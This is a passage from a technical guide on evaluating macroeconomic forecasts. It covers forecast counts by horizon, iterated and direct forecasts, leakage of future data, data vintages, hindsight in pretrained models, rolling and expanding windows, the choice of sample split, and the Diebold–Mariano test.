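Storing the mean and variance from each draw in step 4, as well as the LPL, lets the economist score the same forecasts later against a different estimate of GDP without re-estimating anything. With 5,000 draws, three variables, four horizons and 127 origins, the means and variances come to about 15 million numbers per model, or roughly 120 megabytes.

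Step 3 usually takes most of the computing time, and some studies don't repeat it every quarter. *LGB+* re-estimates its models every eight quarters, so the coefficients can be seven quarters old, though each forecast still uses the latest data as inputs. This may make the forecasts somewhat less accurate, but they still use no future information.

### Counting the forecasts

Clark and McCracken work through the count for a sample of 262 quarters, from 1947Q1 to 2012Q2. The first estimation sample has 132 quarters and ends in 1979Q4. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the last usable origin is quarter 258, or 2011Q2, because its outcome arrives in quarter 262. That gives 258 − 132 + 1 = 127 origins. (Their text dates the forecasting period from 1980Q1, but their formulas start at quarter 132, which is 1979Q4.)

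With $T$ quarters in total and $R$ in the first estimation sample, the number of forecasts at horizon $h$ is $T - R - h + 1$, so each extra quarter of horizon costs one forecast:

| Horizon | Last origin | First outcome | Last outcome | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2012Q1 | 1980Q1 | 2012Q2 | 130 |
| 2 | 2011Q4 | 1980Q2 | 2012Q2 | 129 |
| 4 | 2011Q2 | 1980Q4 | 2012Q2 | 127 |
| 8 | 2010Q2 | 1981Q4 | 2012Q2 | 123 |
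| 12 | 2009Q2 | 1982Q4 | 2012Q2 | 119 |

The evaluation loses 11 of 130 forecasts at horizon 12. The missing outcomes run from 1980Q1 to 1982Q3, which covers the 1980 recession and most of the one that followed. A model could have a lower MAE at twelve quarters than at one just because its twelve-quarter forecasts aren't scored on those outcomes. An economist who wants to compare accuracy across horizons should score all of them on 1982Q4 to 2012Q2.

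Comparing models on different quarters can make equally accurate models look different. Suppose two models both have an average absolute error of 4 points in the 12 quarters from 1980 to 1982 and 1.8 points in the other 118. Each model's MAE over all 130 quarters is 2.0. If one model has no forecasts for 1980 to 1982, its MAE is 1.8, and it seems to beat the other by 10 percent. Forecasts can be missing because one of a model's series starts late or because its simulation fails at some origins. The economist should then drop those quarters for every model, or fill the gaps by a rule set in advance, such as using the benchmark's forecast.

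Transformations and lags also use up observations at the start of the sample. GDP growth begins one quarter after GDP does, and a model with four lags can't be fitted to the first four quarters of its data. *Bayesian VARs* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2011) uses monthly US data from January 1973 and compares models with up to 12 lags. It starts every estimation sample in February 1974 so that all the models are estimated on the same number of observations, whether they have one lag or twelve.

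Studies should report the number of forecasts at each horizon. Lima and colleagues first estimate their models on data from 1965Q1 to 2004Q4 and end their evaluation in 2019Q4. That leaves 60 outcomes for one-quarter-ahead forecasts, but their charts of cumulative scores cover only 56. Readers have to guess the reason, which may be a good one, such as using a common sample for several horizons.

### Iterated and direct forecasts

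In an autoregression with one lag, $y_t = c + b\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, substituting each forecast into the next gives the iterated forecast for any horizon:

$$\hat y_{t+h|t} = \hat c\,(1 + \hat b + \dots + \hat b^{\,h-1}) + \hat b^{\,h}\, y_t$$

The direct method estimates $y_t = c_h + b_h\,y_{t-h} + \varepsilon_{h,t}$ for each horizon and uses it once:

$$\hat y_{t+h|t} = \hat c_h + \hat b_h\, y_t$$

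If the one-lag equation is correct, then $b_h = b^h$ and $c_h = c\,(1 + b + \dots + b^{h-1})$, so the two forecasts are identical in large enough samples. With the earlier illustrative values of $c = 2.17$, $b = 0.3$ and latest growth of 4.3 percent, both methods should give 3.07 + 0.008 × 4.3, or about 3.11 percent, four quarters ahead.

The direct and iterated forecasts differ in samples of ordinary size. The first estimation sample of 132 quarters contains 128 pairs of observations four quarters apart, which gives the direct slope a standard error of about 0.1. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the slope is 0.11 instead of 0.008, and the forecast rises from 3.11 to 3.23. A similar error in the iterated method, with $b$ estimated at 0.38, raises the forecast only to 3.13, because 0.38 to the fourth power is 0.02.

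The direct method is less sensitive than the iterated method to a misspecified equation. Suppose inflation has a correlation of 0.6 with its value one quarter earlier and still 0.5 with its value four quarters earlier, as a slow-moving trend plus temporary noise would produce. When inflation is 3 points above average, the iterated one-lag model forecasts only 0.4 points above average a year later, since 0.6 to the fourth power is 0.13. The direct regression estimates a slope of 0.5 and forecasts 1.5 points. Adding lags to the one-quarter equation would also correct much of the iterated model's error.

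In BVARs, the evidence slightly favours iterated over direct forecasts. Carriero and colleagues compared the two in a monthly model of 18 US series, with forecasts for 1986 to 2010. With one lag and a fixed prior, the average and median RMSE ratios were very close to one, and each method was more accurate in about half of the cases. The direct method did much better for inflation at longer horizons, which they attribute to the single lag. In nine-variable models for France and the UK, the iterated method was clearly better, but only by 2 to 4 percent on average. Clark and McCracken cite later work by the same three economists in which the methods were again comparable, with iterating slightly better, especially for density forecasts.

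Iterated and direct forecasts also differ in how their predictive densities are computed. Iterating requires simulation because the forecast depends on powers of uncertain coefficients. Point forecasts can avoid this by using the average coefficients, which changed RMSE ratios for the US only in the third decimal place. But this gives no density, so a study that reports ALPL still has to simulate. Under a standard prior, a direct BVAR has a closed-form density at every horizon, but the formula assumes that errors are uncorrelated over time. Direct forecast errors overlap beyond one quarter ahead, so the formula is only an approximation at those horizons.

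### Growth in the fourth quarter or over four quarters

"Growth four quarters ahead" can mean growth in the fourth quarter, $y_{t+4}$, or average growth over all four:

$$\bar y_{t,4} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(y_{t+1} + y_{t+2} + y_{t+3} + y_{t+4})$$

With log growth rates, the average equals GDP growth over the whole year. It is much easier to forecast than growth in the fourth quarter alone, because errors in different quarters partly cancel. In the illustrative autoregression, where shocks have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 2.62 points for the fourth quarter and 1.61 for the average. If the coefficients are known and the errors are normal, the MAEs are 2.09 and 1.28, and the expected LPL is 0.49 higher for the average. A reader who confused the two targets would mistake these differences for a large improvement in the forecasts.

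Even after dividing by a benchmark, a model that is good only at short horizons can score well on a measure labeled "four quarters ahead", because the average includes the first quarter, where models differ most.

The four separate quarterly densities don't determine the density of average growth over the four quarters, so it has to be computed separately. With simulated paths, the point forecast is the median of the within-draw averages. For the LPL, the one-step method from the previous sections still works. Given simulated growth in the first three quarters, the average equals $a$ only if growth in the fourth quarter is $4a$ minus their sum. So the density of the average at $a$ is four times the one-step density at that value, averaged over the draws. An economist who uses direct forecasts can't combine them this way and should regress average growth itself on the data at the origin.

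### How future information gets in

Future information can enter the evaluation through almost any step that uses the data before or after estimation, even when each model is estimated only on past quarters.

Scaling is a common way for future data to leak into forecasts. Many models need series with a mean of zero and a variance of one, and it is easy to compute the mean and variance from the full sample at the start. This does no harm to plain least squares with an intercept, because the coefficients adjust. But a model without an intercept, or with a penalty on large coefficients, pulls its forecasts toward the mean used in the scaling. Suppose inflation is 8 percent, its average so far is 5 percent, its full-sample average is 3.5 percent, and the model closes half the gap to the average in a year. The forecast is 6.5 percent using the average so far and 5.75 percent using the full-sample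 average. If inflation then drops to 4 percent, the leak reduces the error from 2.5 to 1.75 percentage points.

Recomputing the mean and variance at each forecast origin keeps later data out of the scaling. *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP* (Jung, 2025), which estimates monthly GDP from quarterly figures, splits the data first and then scales them using only the training sample's mean and variance. *LGB+* does the same, and also multiplies its forecasts by a correction factor that it re-estimates on each window's training data.

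Seasonal adjustment is a less visible source of leakage from future data. Agencies estimate seasonal patterns with moving averages that use both earlier and later observations, so the adjusted figure for one quarter depends on later quarters. Trends from a two-sided filter and factors extracted once from the full panel have the same problem. The economist should redo the filtering or extraction at each forecast origin. For seasonal adjustment, that means adjusting the raw series again or using the adjusted figures the agency had published by then.

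**Tuning** on the evaluation sample means choosing the prior or the number of lags that gives the best scores and then reporting those scores. Lima and colleagues score 30 combinations of two prior settings on their evaluation quarters to show how sensitive the results are. This is informative as long as the headline results use values fixed beforehand, as theirs do. Reporting the best of the 30 as the headline result would tend to overstate accuracy. If 30 equally good settings had independent noise in their ALPLs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest-scoring one would look about 0.04 better than it is.

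A forecaster can instead choose the model settings again at each origin, using only data up to then. Carriero and colleagues did this by maximizing the marginal likelihood over 16 values for the tightness of the prior and five lag lengths. The chosen tightness changed little over time, and the chosen lag length rose from one to two in 1989. Choosing the lag length this way lowered RMSE by 1 to 2 percent on average relative to a single lag. A fixed length of 12 lags lowered it by about 4 percent, and Carriero and colleagues recommend it. But nobody could have known in 1986 that 12 lags would do best, so the 4 percent is a fair estimate of the gain only for forecasts made after their sample. Jung uses a rule for neural networks that takes less computation, choosing the architecture on the first estimation window and re-estimating only the weights afterwards.

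Direct regressions make it easy to train on future data by mistake. At origin $t$, the last usable pair is $y_{t-h}$ and $y_t$. If the program matches each quarter's data with growth $h$ quarters later and then keeps all rows up to $t$, the last $h$ rows contain future outcomes, including the one the model is about to forecast.

Because of publication lags, a forecaster at the end of a quarter knows that quarter's interest rates but not its GDP, while a dataset downloaded later has both. *LGB+* uses the previous quarter's values for 37 slowly published series, including output, productivity and compensation, so that each forecast uses only figures that were realistically available.

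The choice of variables can also reflect hindsight. *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors* makes its first forecasts from 2001Q4, with 22 series that include the excess bond premium, which measures the extra return investors demand on corporate bonds beyond the expected cost of defaults. Gilchrist and Zakrajšek introduced the measure in 2012, after a financial crisis had shown why it was useful. The linear benchmark uses the same series, so the comparison between the two models is still fair, but the scores probably overstate how well a forecaster could have done before 2012.

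One can test for most of these mistakes by replacing every value after a given origin with random numbers and rerunning the program with the same random seed. If the forecasts from that origin change, they used data from after it. The test can't detect variables chosen in hindsight, or past values that the agency has since revised.

### Data vintages

Statistical agencies revise their figures for years, and the version of a series available on a given date is called a data vintage. Most evaluations use a single recent vintage throughout, which economists call a "pseudo real time" or "pseudo out-of-sample" exercise. Carriero and colleagues describe theirs as never using information that was unavailable at the time of the forecast. Their forecasts do exclude observations from later dates, but because they use one dataset ending in 2010, its 1985 figures may include revisions that were not yet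 available when a forecast would have been made.

In a real-time evaluation, the economist loads a different vintage at each origin. Vintages can differ a lot in the most recent quarters, which have the most influence on the forecast. The BEA's revision of 2026Q3 growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent moves the illustrative autoregression's forecast for 2026Q4 from 3.2 to 3.5 percent, and moves a random walk's forecast by the full 0.9 points.

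Revised data favour some models over others. Suppose growth is the sum of a signal and a shock, each with a variance of 1. A predictor measures the signal perfectly after revisions, but its first release contains noise with a variance of 0.25. The forecast error has a variance of 1 with revised data. With the first release, the best possible forecast has an error variance of 1.2, so its MAE is about 10 percent higher. A model built on interest rates, which are not revised, has the same error in both cases. An evaluation on revised data could therefore rank the first model ahead of the second even if the second forecast better in practice. Comparing survey forecasts with a model on revised data similarly puts the survey at a disadvantage, because the panelists had to work with the first releases.

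Using vintages also creates a problem within each estimation sample, because the older quarters have been revised many times and the newest not at all. The forecaster therefore estimates the model's coefficients on revised figures and applies them to unrevised ones. Some economists avoid this by estimating only on figures at the same stage of revision, such as the first release for every quarter.

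The economist must also choose which version of the outcome to score against:

- **The first release** is what markets and policymakers see first, and it is close in definition to the data the forecaster had. But it is the least complete measure of what happened.
- **A later release of fixed age**, such as the BEA's third estimate, includes more source data and treats every quarter alike.
- **The latest vintage** is probably closest to the truth, but it treats quarters unequally, since those from 2005 have had two decades of revisions and those from last year almost none. It also includes changes of definition. In 2013, for example, the BEA began to count research and development as investment and revised past GDP accordingly, which no forecaster in 2005 was trying to predict.

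A later data release, published a fixed time after each target period, is a sensible default for comparing models. Storing the means and variances in step 4 makes it easy to check whether the models' ranking changes with a different release.

Data revisions affect test statistics as well as forecast scores. Clark and McCracken summarize their earlier work extending the standard theory of forecast comparison to real-time data. Many test statistics still follow a normal distribution in large samples, but revisions change its variance, so a test designed for fully revised data can be misleading when applied to real-time vintages. Clark and McCracken stress that this matters especially for VARs, because the central banks that use them have to forecast from the vintage available at the time.

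### Models that have already seen the outcomes

The expanding window assumes that estimation at the origin is the only time a model learns from data. This is false for pretrained models, whose developers have already fitted millions or billions of parameters to a large collection of data. A time-series foundation model, for example, learns from many thousands of series and then forecasts a new one without further estimation:

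$$\hat y_{t+h|t} = f(y_{1:t};\, \hat\theta), \qquad \hat\theta \text{ fitted to data up to } S > t+h$$

The economist can cut off $y_{1:t}$ at any origin, but the parameters $\hat\theta$ stay the same in every round and may reflect data from the quarter being forecast. Fine-tuning, which re-estimates the parameters on the expanding window, starts from $\hat\theta$ and doesn't remove any such information.

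*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) tests six families of these models on 120 monthly US series, with forecasts for 1985 to 2019. The listed training data for at least three of the models, including Salesforce's Moirai, contain a large subset of these series. Because the training data have no time stamps, it is hard to rebuild a model as of an earlier date, and doing so usually takes too much computing power anyway.

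Taken at face value, the best models are about as accurate as standard methods. One month ahead, the median RMSE relative to an autoregression was 0.961 for Amazon's Chronos, 0.965 for a factor model and 0.983 for a BVAR. Chronos-2, a newer version, reached 0.945 and had the lowest median at all four reported horizons.

To see how much hindsight might help, they gave the standard methods the same advantage by estimating the BVAR and the factor model on all data up to December 2022 and then "forecasting" 1985 to 2019. Both models improved greatly. The box plots of their relative RMSEs lay entirely below one, and both clearly beat the foundation models.

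This shows that hindsight can improve scores by far more than the gaps between serious models, but it doesn't measure how much hindsight the foundation models had. A BVAR with 120 series and six lags has 721 coefficients per equation, all fitted to these series, so full-sample estimates absorb many of the shocks on which the economist then scores them. A foundation model spreads its parameters over energy, transport, web traffic and many other domains, and may retain little information about any one series, so its advantage from hindsight could be anywhere from zero to large.

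Some strong results may reflect training data that overlap the evaluation period. Google's TimesFM had a median relative RMSE of 0.555 for housing series twelve months ahead, partly because it predicted the collapse of 2007 to 2009, which the standard models missed. It may have used a pattern that linear models can't represent, or its training data may have included series that recorded the collapse. The same doubt applies to the pretrained models' strong results in 2020 to 2022, a period their training data include, and to the gains from combining them with a BVAR. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge both concerns. The doubt also applies to Chronos-2, although they interpret its improvement as evidence of real progress.

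Text-based language models have the same problem in a form that is harder to trace. A chatbot asked to forecast 2008Q4 from data up to 2008Q3 may have been trained on thousands of articles about what happened next, and telling it to ignore later events doesn't remove them from its parameters. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici had already warned in a 2024 St. Louis Fed working paper, which the 2026 study cites, that pretraining makes the usual out-of-sample exercise problematic for language models.

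The clean solution is to score only outcomes that the agency published after the model's training data end. For a model with data up to December 2024, that leaves seven quarterly GDP figures by the end of 2026, from 2025Q1 to 2026Q3, which is too few to rank models. The economist could use a longer sample if the model was trained only on simulated series or retrained with a strict date limit. If neither is available, the economist can still report the scores, but alongside those of standard models estimated with the same hindsight. Recording forecasts before the outcomes are known will slowly build a better sample.

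### Three recent designs

The three studies below forecast US GDP growth and other series with quarterly data, mostly from FRED-QD, a database maintained by the St. Louis Fed. The third, *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues, 2025), links a few hidden factors to the observed series through flexible curves.

| | *A Flexible Approach* | *LGB+* | Chernis and colleagues |
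|---|---|---|---|
| Data start | 1976Q3 | 1961Q2 | 1965Q1 |
| First origin | 2001Q4 | 2007Q1 | 1991Q4 |
| Last outcome | 2023Q4 | 2025Q1 | 2023Q4 |
| Quarters left out | None | 2020Q1–2021Q4 for GDP growth | None |
| Horizons (quarters) | 1 to 12 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 4, 8 |
| Multi-quarter method | Iterated | Direct | Iterated |
| GDP outcomes, one quarter ahead | 88 | 64 | 128 |
| Benchmark | Linear BVAR | Autoregression with four lags | Linear factor model with stochastic volatility |

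The first forecast origins are up to about 15 years apart, and the first estimation samples range from 102 to 184 quarters. At the longest horizon, *A Flexible Approach* has 77 outcomes, and Chernis and colleagues have 121. Chernis and colleagues run 16 versions of their model, varying the number of factors, the type of curve and the volatility, and use the evaluation to judge which choices work. They report all 16, so a reader can see how much the result depends on the version, but the best version's score benefits from hindsight.

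A relative score of 0.93 in one of these studies can't be compared with 0.93 in another, because the benchmarks and the quarters differ. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, the three evaluations share only 59 outcomes, from 2007Q2 to 2019Q4 and from 2022Q1 to 2023Q4. Other economists can make the comparison on those quarters if the studies publish their forecasts and scores quarter by quarter.

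## Expanding or rolling windows, and where the evaluation should start

An expanding window never discards a quarter, so a model that forecasts 2026 still learns from 1960. This helps if the economy works roughly as it did then and hurts if it has changed. Economists who worry about change often use a rolling window instead. A few estimate each model once, on the first sample, and keep those coefficients for every later forecast, which econometricians call the fixed scheme. All three schemes begin with the same estimates and then diverge:

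| Scheme | Estimation sample at origin 1999Q4 | Estimation sample at origin 2009Q4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding | 1960Q1–1999Q4 | 1960Q1–2009Q4 |
| Rolling | 1960Q1–1999Q4 | 1970Q1–2009Q4 |
| Fixed | 1960Q1–1999Q4 | 1960Q1–1999Q4 |

The fixed scheme saves computing time but never learns from new data, so the serious choice is between the other two.

### A mean that shifts

Suppose average GDP growth shifts by $d$ points after 80 quarters, and 40 quarters have passed since. Growth varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 2, and the model simply forecasts the estimated mean. The expanding estimate averages all 120 quarters. Two-thirds of them come from before the shift, so it misses the new mean by $2d/3$ on average, and its variance is $2^2/120 = 0.033$. A rolling window of 40 quarters has no bias, but its variance is $2^2/40 = 0.1$. The expanding window therefore has the smaller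 expected squared error when

$$\left(\tfrac{2d}{3}\right)^2 + 0.033 < 0.1$$

which holds for $d$ below about 0.39. The table adds a rolling window of 60 quarters and gives the expected squared error of each estimated mean.

| Shift $d$ | Expanding (120 quarters) | Rolling (60 quarters) | Rolling (40 quarters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.478 | 0.178 | 0.100 |
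| 2 | 1.811 | 0.511 | 0.100 |

For a shift of half a point, the 60-quarter window is the best of the three, although a third of its data come from before the shift.

With $n_1$ quarters before the shift and $n_2$ after it, the expanding window beats a rolling window that starts exactly at the shift when

$$d < \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two periods' averages. Even an economist who knew the date of the shift should ignore it if it is smaller than one standard error, or 0.39 points here. Conventional tests detect a shift only if it is at least about two standard errors, or 0.77 points. Shifts between 0.39 and 0.77 points are therefore large enough to make the expanding window worse but too small to detect reliably.

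The break-even point also depends on how recent the shift is. Ten quarters after the shift, it is 0.67 points instead of 0.39, because ten quarters of data give only a rough estimate of the new mean. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Averaging Forecasts from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities*, summarize earlier work similarly, writing that a model with constant parameters may forecast better after a small, recent break, while one that adapts will probably do better after a large break well in the past.

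Longer samples help larger models more. Estimating $k$ coefficients on $n$ quarters adds roughly $k\sigma^2/n$ to the variance of a forecast error. A VAR with three variables and four lags has 13 coefficients per equation. If only the mean shifts, the break-even point in the first example rises by a factor of $\sqrt{13}$, to about 1.4 points.

The effect on the scores is smaller than you might expect from the table, because most of a forecast error comes from the shock. The expanding window's MAE is 4.6 percent higher than the 40-quarter window's after a shift of one point, and 0.8 percent lower with no shift.

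A change in variance can affect ALPL without affecting MAE. Suppose the mean is stable, but growth had a standard deviation of 4 for 80 quarters and of 2 for the last 40. Here an expanding window of all 120 quarters and a rolling window of the last 40 estimate the mean equally precisely, so their MAEs are the same. But a constant-variance model fitted to all 120 quarters estimates a standard deviation of about 3.5, and its expected LPL is 0.22 below that of the true density. When the model is fitted to the last 40 quarters, the gap is only about 0.03.

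### The case for each scheme

The best argument for a rolling window is that economies change, nobody knows when or how, and dropping old data requires no theory of the change. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compared forecasts of monthly inflation from rolling windows of 60 to 360 months and an expanding window that began with 360. Accuracy improved strongly between 60 and 120 months. Beyond that it changed little, with slightly larger errors for the 360-month and expanding windows. The study recommends 120 to 240 months, or 40 to 80 quarters.

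The best argument for an expanding window is that a short window drops rare events. A 40-quarter window ending in 2019Q4 contains no US recession, so a constant-variance model estimated on it would have produced a very narrow density for early 2020. Differences between two models' one-quarter-ahead log scores also add up to a log Bayes factor only if the window expands.

Moreover, a model can discount old data itself. Suppose the model assumes that mean growth follows a random walk with steps of 0.1 points per quarter, and that shocks still have a standard deviation of 2. After a long sample, its best estimate of the current mean is a weighted average of all past quarters:

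$$\hat\mu_t = \sum_{j \ge 0} K(1-K)^j\, y_{t-j}, \qquad K \approx 0.049$$

The latest quarter gets a weight of 4.9 percent, and each earlier one gets 4.9 percent less than the quarter after it. Forty quarters after a shift, data from before the shift have a total weight of 14 percent, compared with 67 percent in the plain average. The variance is about 0.1, the same as for the 40-quarter rolling window. Stochastic volatility discounts old data about the size of shocks in a similar way. A rolling window would change the estimated mean little in such a model but would leave less data for estimating how fast the mean drifts.

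An experiment in *SynForecast* (2026) illustrates the difference between gradual discounting and a short window. It used simulated monthly series of 144 observations, each in two versions that were identical until one received a large level shift. Exponential smoothing, which fits the whole history but gives recent data more weight, forecast only slightly worse when the shift came six or more months before the forecasts began. A neural network that used only the last 18 observations was almost unaffected by older shifts but did badly when the shift fell inside its window, so a short window does not protect against a recent break.

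Hardy and Korobilis (2025) argue in *Learning from crises* that time-varying coefficients that follow random walks may adapt too slowly to abrupt changes such as the pandemic. In a VAR, the prior that controls so many drifting coefficients also tends to keep most of them nearly constant. They found that the intercepts of such a VAR barely moved compared with those of a simple one-variable model. Their alternative ties changes in the coefficients to observed indicators, such as measures of uncertainty, and it often improved forecasts for the United States and the euro area. An expanding window can therefore still be a problem for a VAR with time-varying coefficients.

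### What happened with small VARs

*Forecasting with Small Macroeconomic VARs in the Presence of Instabilities* (Clark and McCracken, 2007) is the most extensive comparison. It uses 18 VARs, each with one measure of output, one of inflation and one short-term interest rate, and applies 86 forecasting methods to each. The methods include expanding windows, rolling windows of 60 quarters, least squares with geometrically declining weights on old data, corrections for shifts in the intercept, time-varying parameters and averages of several forecasts. The forecasts cover 1970 to 2005 and use the data vintages available at the time.

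Fixed-length rolling windows and declining weights consistently ranked among the worst methods by RMSE. In every case summarized, a VAR was less accurate on average when estimated on a rolling window than on all the data. For one specification with two lags, the average rank (1 is best) was 41.2 with the rolling window and 32.8 with the expanding one. Averages of a VAR and a one-variable forecast did best overall, followed by Bayesian VARs with constant or time-varying parameters.

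These results fit the arithmetic above, since a four-lag VAR estimated on 60 quarters has fewer than five observations per coefficient. Rolling windows and declining weights also shorten the effective sample for every coefficient, whether or not it has changed. The comparison is weaker evidence against rolling windows in general, because it used only one window length and no density scores, and because the hard-to-beat one-variable benchmark for inflation, which has very few coefficients, itself used a rolling window of 40 quarters.

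Averaging the two schemes is a sensible compromise. At the break-even shift of 0.39 points in the earlier example, the expanding and 40-quarter estimates both have an expected squared error of 0.100, while their simple average has 0.067. The average is less noisy than the rolling estimate and has half the bias of the expanding one.

Newer work has not settled whether expanding or rolling windows forecast better. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* reran its US inflation forecasts with an expanding window in place of its usual rolling one. The conclusions were identical for 1990 to 2019, and the differences were minor for the pandemic and later years. The ranking of its methods therefore hardly depended on the scheme, but these results don't show which scheme forecast better.

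Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, uses the data to choose the window length for regressions on a few factors extracted from many series. When the coefficients change smoothly, the estimation error from a window of $R$ out of $T$ quarters has one part that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{R}$ and another that grows like $R/T$. The procedure first estimates the current coefficients on a long window, allowing for a linear trend in them. It then picks the shorter window whose forecast is closest to the one those estimates imply. This reduced squared errors substantially in simulations, but the study doesn't test it on actual macroeconomic data.

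### Where to start scoring

The first forecast origin divides the data between estimation and evaluation. An earlier origin leaves more outcomes to score, but the first forecasts then come from poorly estimated models, a problem that is worst for large models.

Where the evaluation starts can by itself reverse a ranking. Suppose a VAR with 13 coefficients per equation would have errors 5 percent smaller than those of an autoregression with two coefficients if both sets of coefficients were known. By the rough rule above, the VAR needs about 100 quarters of data before it forecasts better. In an expanding-window evaluation with 160 quarters of data, its MAE relative to the autoregression is about 1.01 if the first estimation sample has 40 quarters and 0.99 if it has 120. The second figure is more relevant for a forecaster choosing a model today, with all 160 quarters available, but it rests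 on only 40 outcomes.

When the economy does change, reversals can be much larger. Clark and McCracken scored 1970–84 and 1985–2005 separately, and the rank correlation between the methods' results in the two periods was only 0.58. In the first period, a VAR that allowed for breaks in its intercepts beat the one-variable benchmark by up to 25 percent in forecasting the output gap a year ahead. In the second, its one-year-ahead RMSE for output was 60 percent above the benchmark's. An evaluation starting in 1970 would average over this change, and one starting in 1985 would leave out the period in which the VAR did well.

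The choice of start date can also include or exclude a single decisive quarter. In the earlier comparison of a narrow and a wide density, the narrow model scored 44.3 log points lower than the wide one in 2020Q2 and 0.05 higher in every other quarter. If scoring runs to 2024Q4, the narrow model's average LPL minus the wide model's is −2.28 when scoring starts in 2020Q2 and +0.05 when it starts one quarter later.

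There is no agreed way to choose the date when the evaluation starts. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) lists several common practices: estimating on the first 20 years, reserving the last 10 or 20 years for scoring, or reporting several evaluation periods. One well-known textbook recommends a date near the end of the sample.

Studies that also tune their models need a second dividing date, where tuning ends and testing begins. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) estimates its models with an expanding window that starts in January 1980. It uses the first part of the out-of-sample period to choose the models' design and settings, and tests them only on the rest. This keeps the test data out of tuning but leaves fewer outcomes for the test.

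### Mining the split

Researchers who can choose the start date may be tempted to report the one that most favours the new model. Hansen and Timmermann calculated how much this can distort a common expanding-window test of whether adding predictors to a regression reduces its squared forecast errors. When the extra predictors are useless, the test should wrongly find an improvement 5 percent of the time. If the researcher tries every start date between 10 and 90 percent of the way through the sample and reports the most favourable result, the rate rises to 15 percent with one useless predictor and nearly 22 percent with five. Searching only between 80 and 90 percent still raises it above 10 percent.

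This can happen even when the researcher is honest. If many economists study the same series and the successful start dates become customary, a researcher who tries only one date can still benefit from the others' search.

Hansen and Timmermann found that false discoveries are most likely with late start dates, while the test best detects real improvements with early ones. Both findings favour an early start, contrary to the textbook advice. Their calculations cover squared errors and nested models, so the exact percentages don't carry over to MAE or ALPL, but the temptation to pick a favourable start date is the same.

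Their inflation example shows how much the result can depend on the start date. They compared a two-lag autoregression for monthly US consumer prices with a version that added four factors extracted from 131 economic series. The data ended in 2007, and the possible start dates ran from mid-1973 to early 2004. The factors showed no sign of helping with the earliest start dates, but appeared to help with many dates after 1979. The most favourable date gave a p-value of about 0.02, meaning a gain that large would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. After correcting for the search over start dates, the gain was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.013 to be significant at 5 percent after this correction.

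Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, found the same problem with the length of rolling windows. In simulations with 200 observations, choosing the best of all windows between 30 and 170 observations raised the rate of false findings from 5 percent to between 17.5 and 25.3 percent. Trying just five lengths raised it above 13 percent. They also warn that a researcher who tries only one window may miss predictability that appears at other lengths.

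Both dangers matter for exchange rates, where published studies have used windows from 93 months to 104 quarters, or about 8 to 26 years. With a 120-month window, a model based on interest-rate differences beat the random walk for Canada and Italy. Rossi and Inoue instead computed the test for a wide range of windows, took the largest or the average result, and compared it with critical values that allow for the search. Even with this adjustment, the evidence for predictability became stronger, mainly from shorter windows. They suggest that this reflects relationships that change over time.

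### What to do in practice

The economist should fix the scheme, any window length and the first origin before seeing any scores, and give a reason for each that doesn't depend on the results. A reasonable default is an expanding window, with scoring starting as soon as the largest model has enough data to be usable. Every model should use the same scheme, unless the window is part of what the study tests.

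If the data have already been explored, as most macroeconomic series have, fixing the date protects less, and the study should also show results for a range of start dates. With an expanding window, this requires no new forecasts, because the forecasts from a given origin are the same wherever scoring begins. The economist averages the stored scores from each possible start date to the end and plots the relative MAE and the ALPL difference against that date, stopping while enough outcomes remain for a meaningful average. The cumulative charts in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* allow a similar check, because a reader can measure how far a line moves from any start date to the end.

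Comparing rolling windows of different lengths requires new forecasts. A 40-quarter window can start forecasting 20 years before a 120-quarter one, so the economist should score both only on the quarters that both forecast.

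## Judging whether a score difference is more than chance

In the earlier example table, the new model's ALPL was 0.05 above the benchmark's over 80 quarters, and its MAE was 5 percent lower. A different 80 quarters would have given different numbers and perhaps a different winner. Economists usually judge such a gap with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, which needs only the two models' scores for each quarter.

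### The Diebold–Mariano test

The test works on the loss differential, the difference between the two models' scores for the same quarter and horizon. If a positive value means that the new model did better, the differentials for the two scores are

$$d_t = |e_t^{\text{bench}}| - |e_t^{\text{new}}| \qquad \text{or} \qquad d_t = \text{LPL}_t^{\text{new}} - \text{LPL}_t^{\text{bench}}$$

where $e_t$ is the error of the point forecast for quarter $t$. The average $\bar d$ is the difference in MAE or the difference in ALPL. The test statistic divides it by its standard error:

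$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{N}}$$

The null hypothesis is that the expected differential is zero. If this is true and the differentials behave the same way throughout the sample, DM is roughly standard normal when $N$ is large, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. Clark and McCracken credit Amisano and Giacomini (2007) with working out the version for log scores.

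Suppose the LPL differences average 0.05, have a standard deviation of 0.4 and are independent over the 80 quarters. The standard error is 0.4/√80 = 0.045, so the statistic is 1.1 and the p-value is 0.26. A 95 percent confidence interval for the expected difference runs from −0.04 to 0.14. The new model might therefore put from 4 percent less to 15 percent more density on the outcomes than the benchmark.

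With the same mean and standard deviation, the statistic would reach 1.96 only after 246 quarters, or about 61 years. If the true gain is 0.05, a test on 80 quarters detects it only about one time in five. An insignificant result in a sample this short is therefore very weak evidence that two models are equally good.

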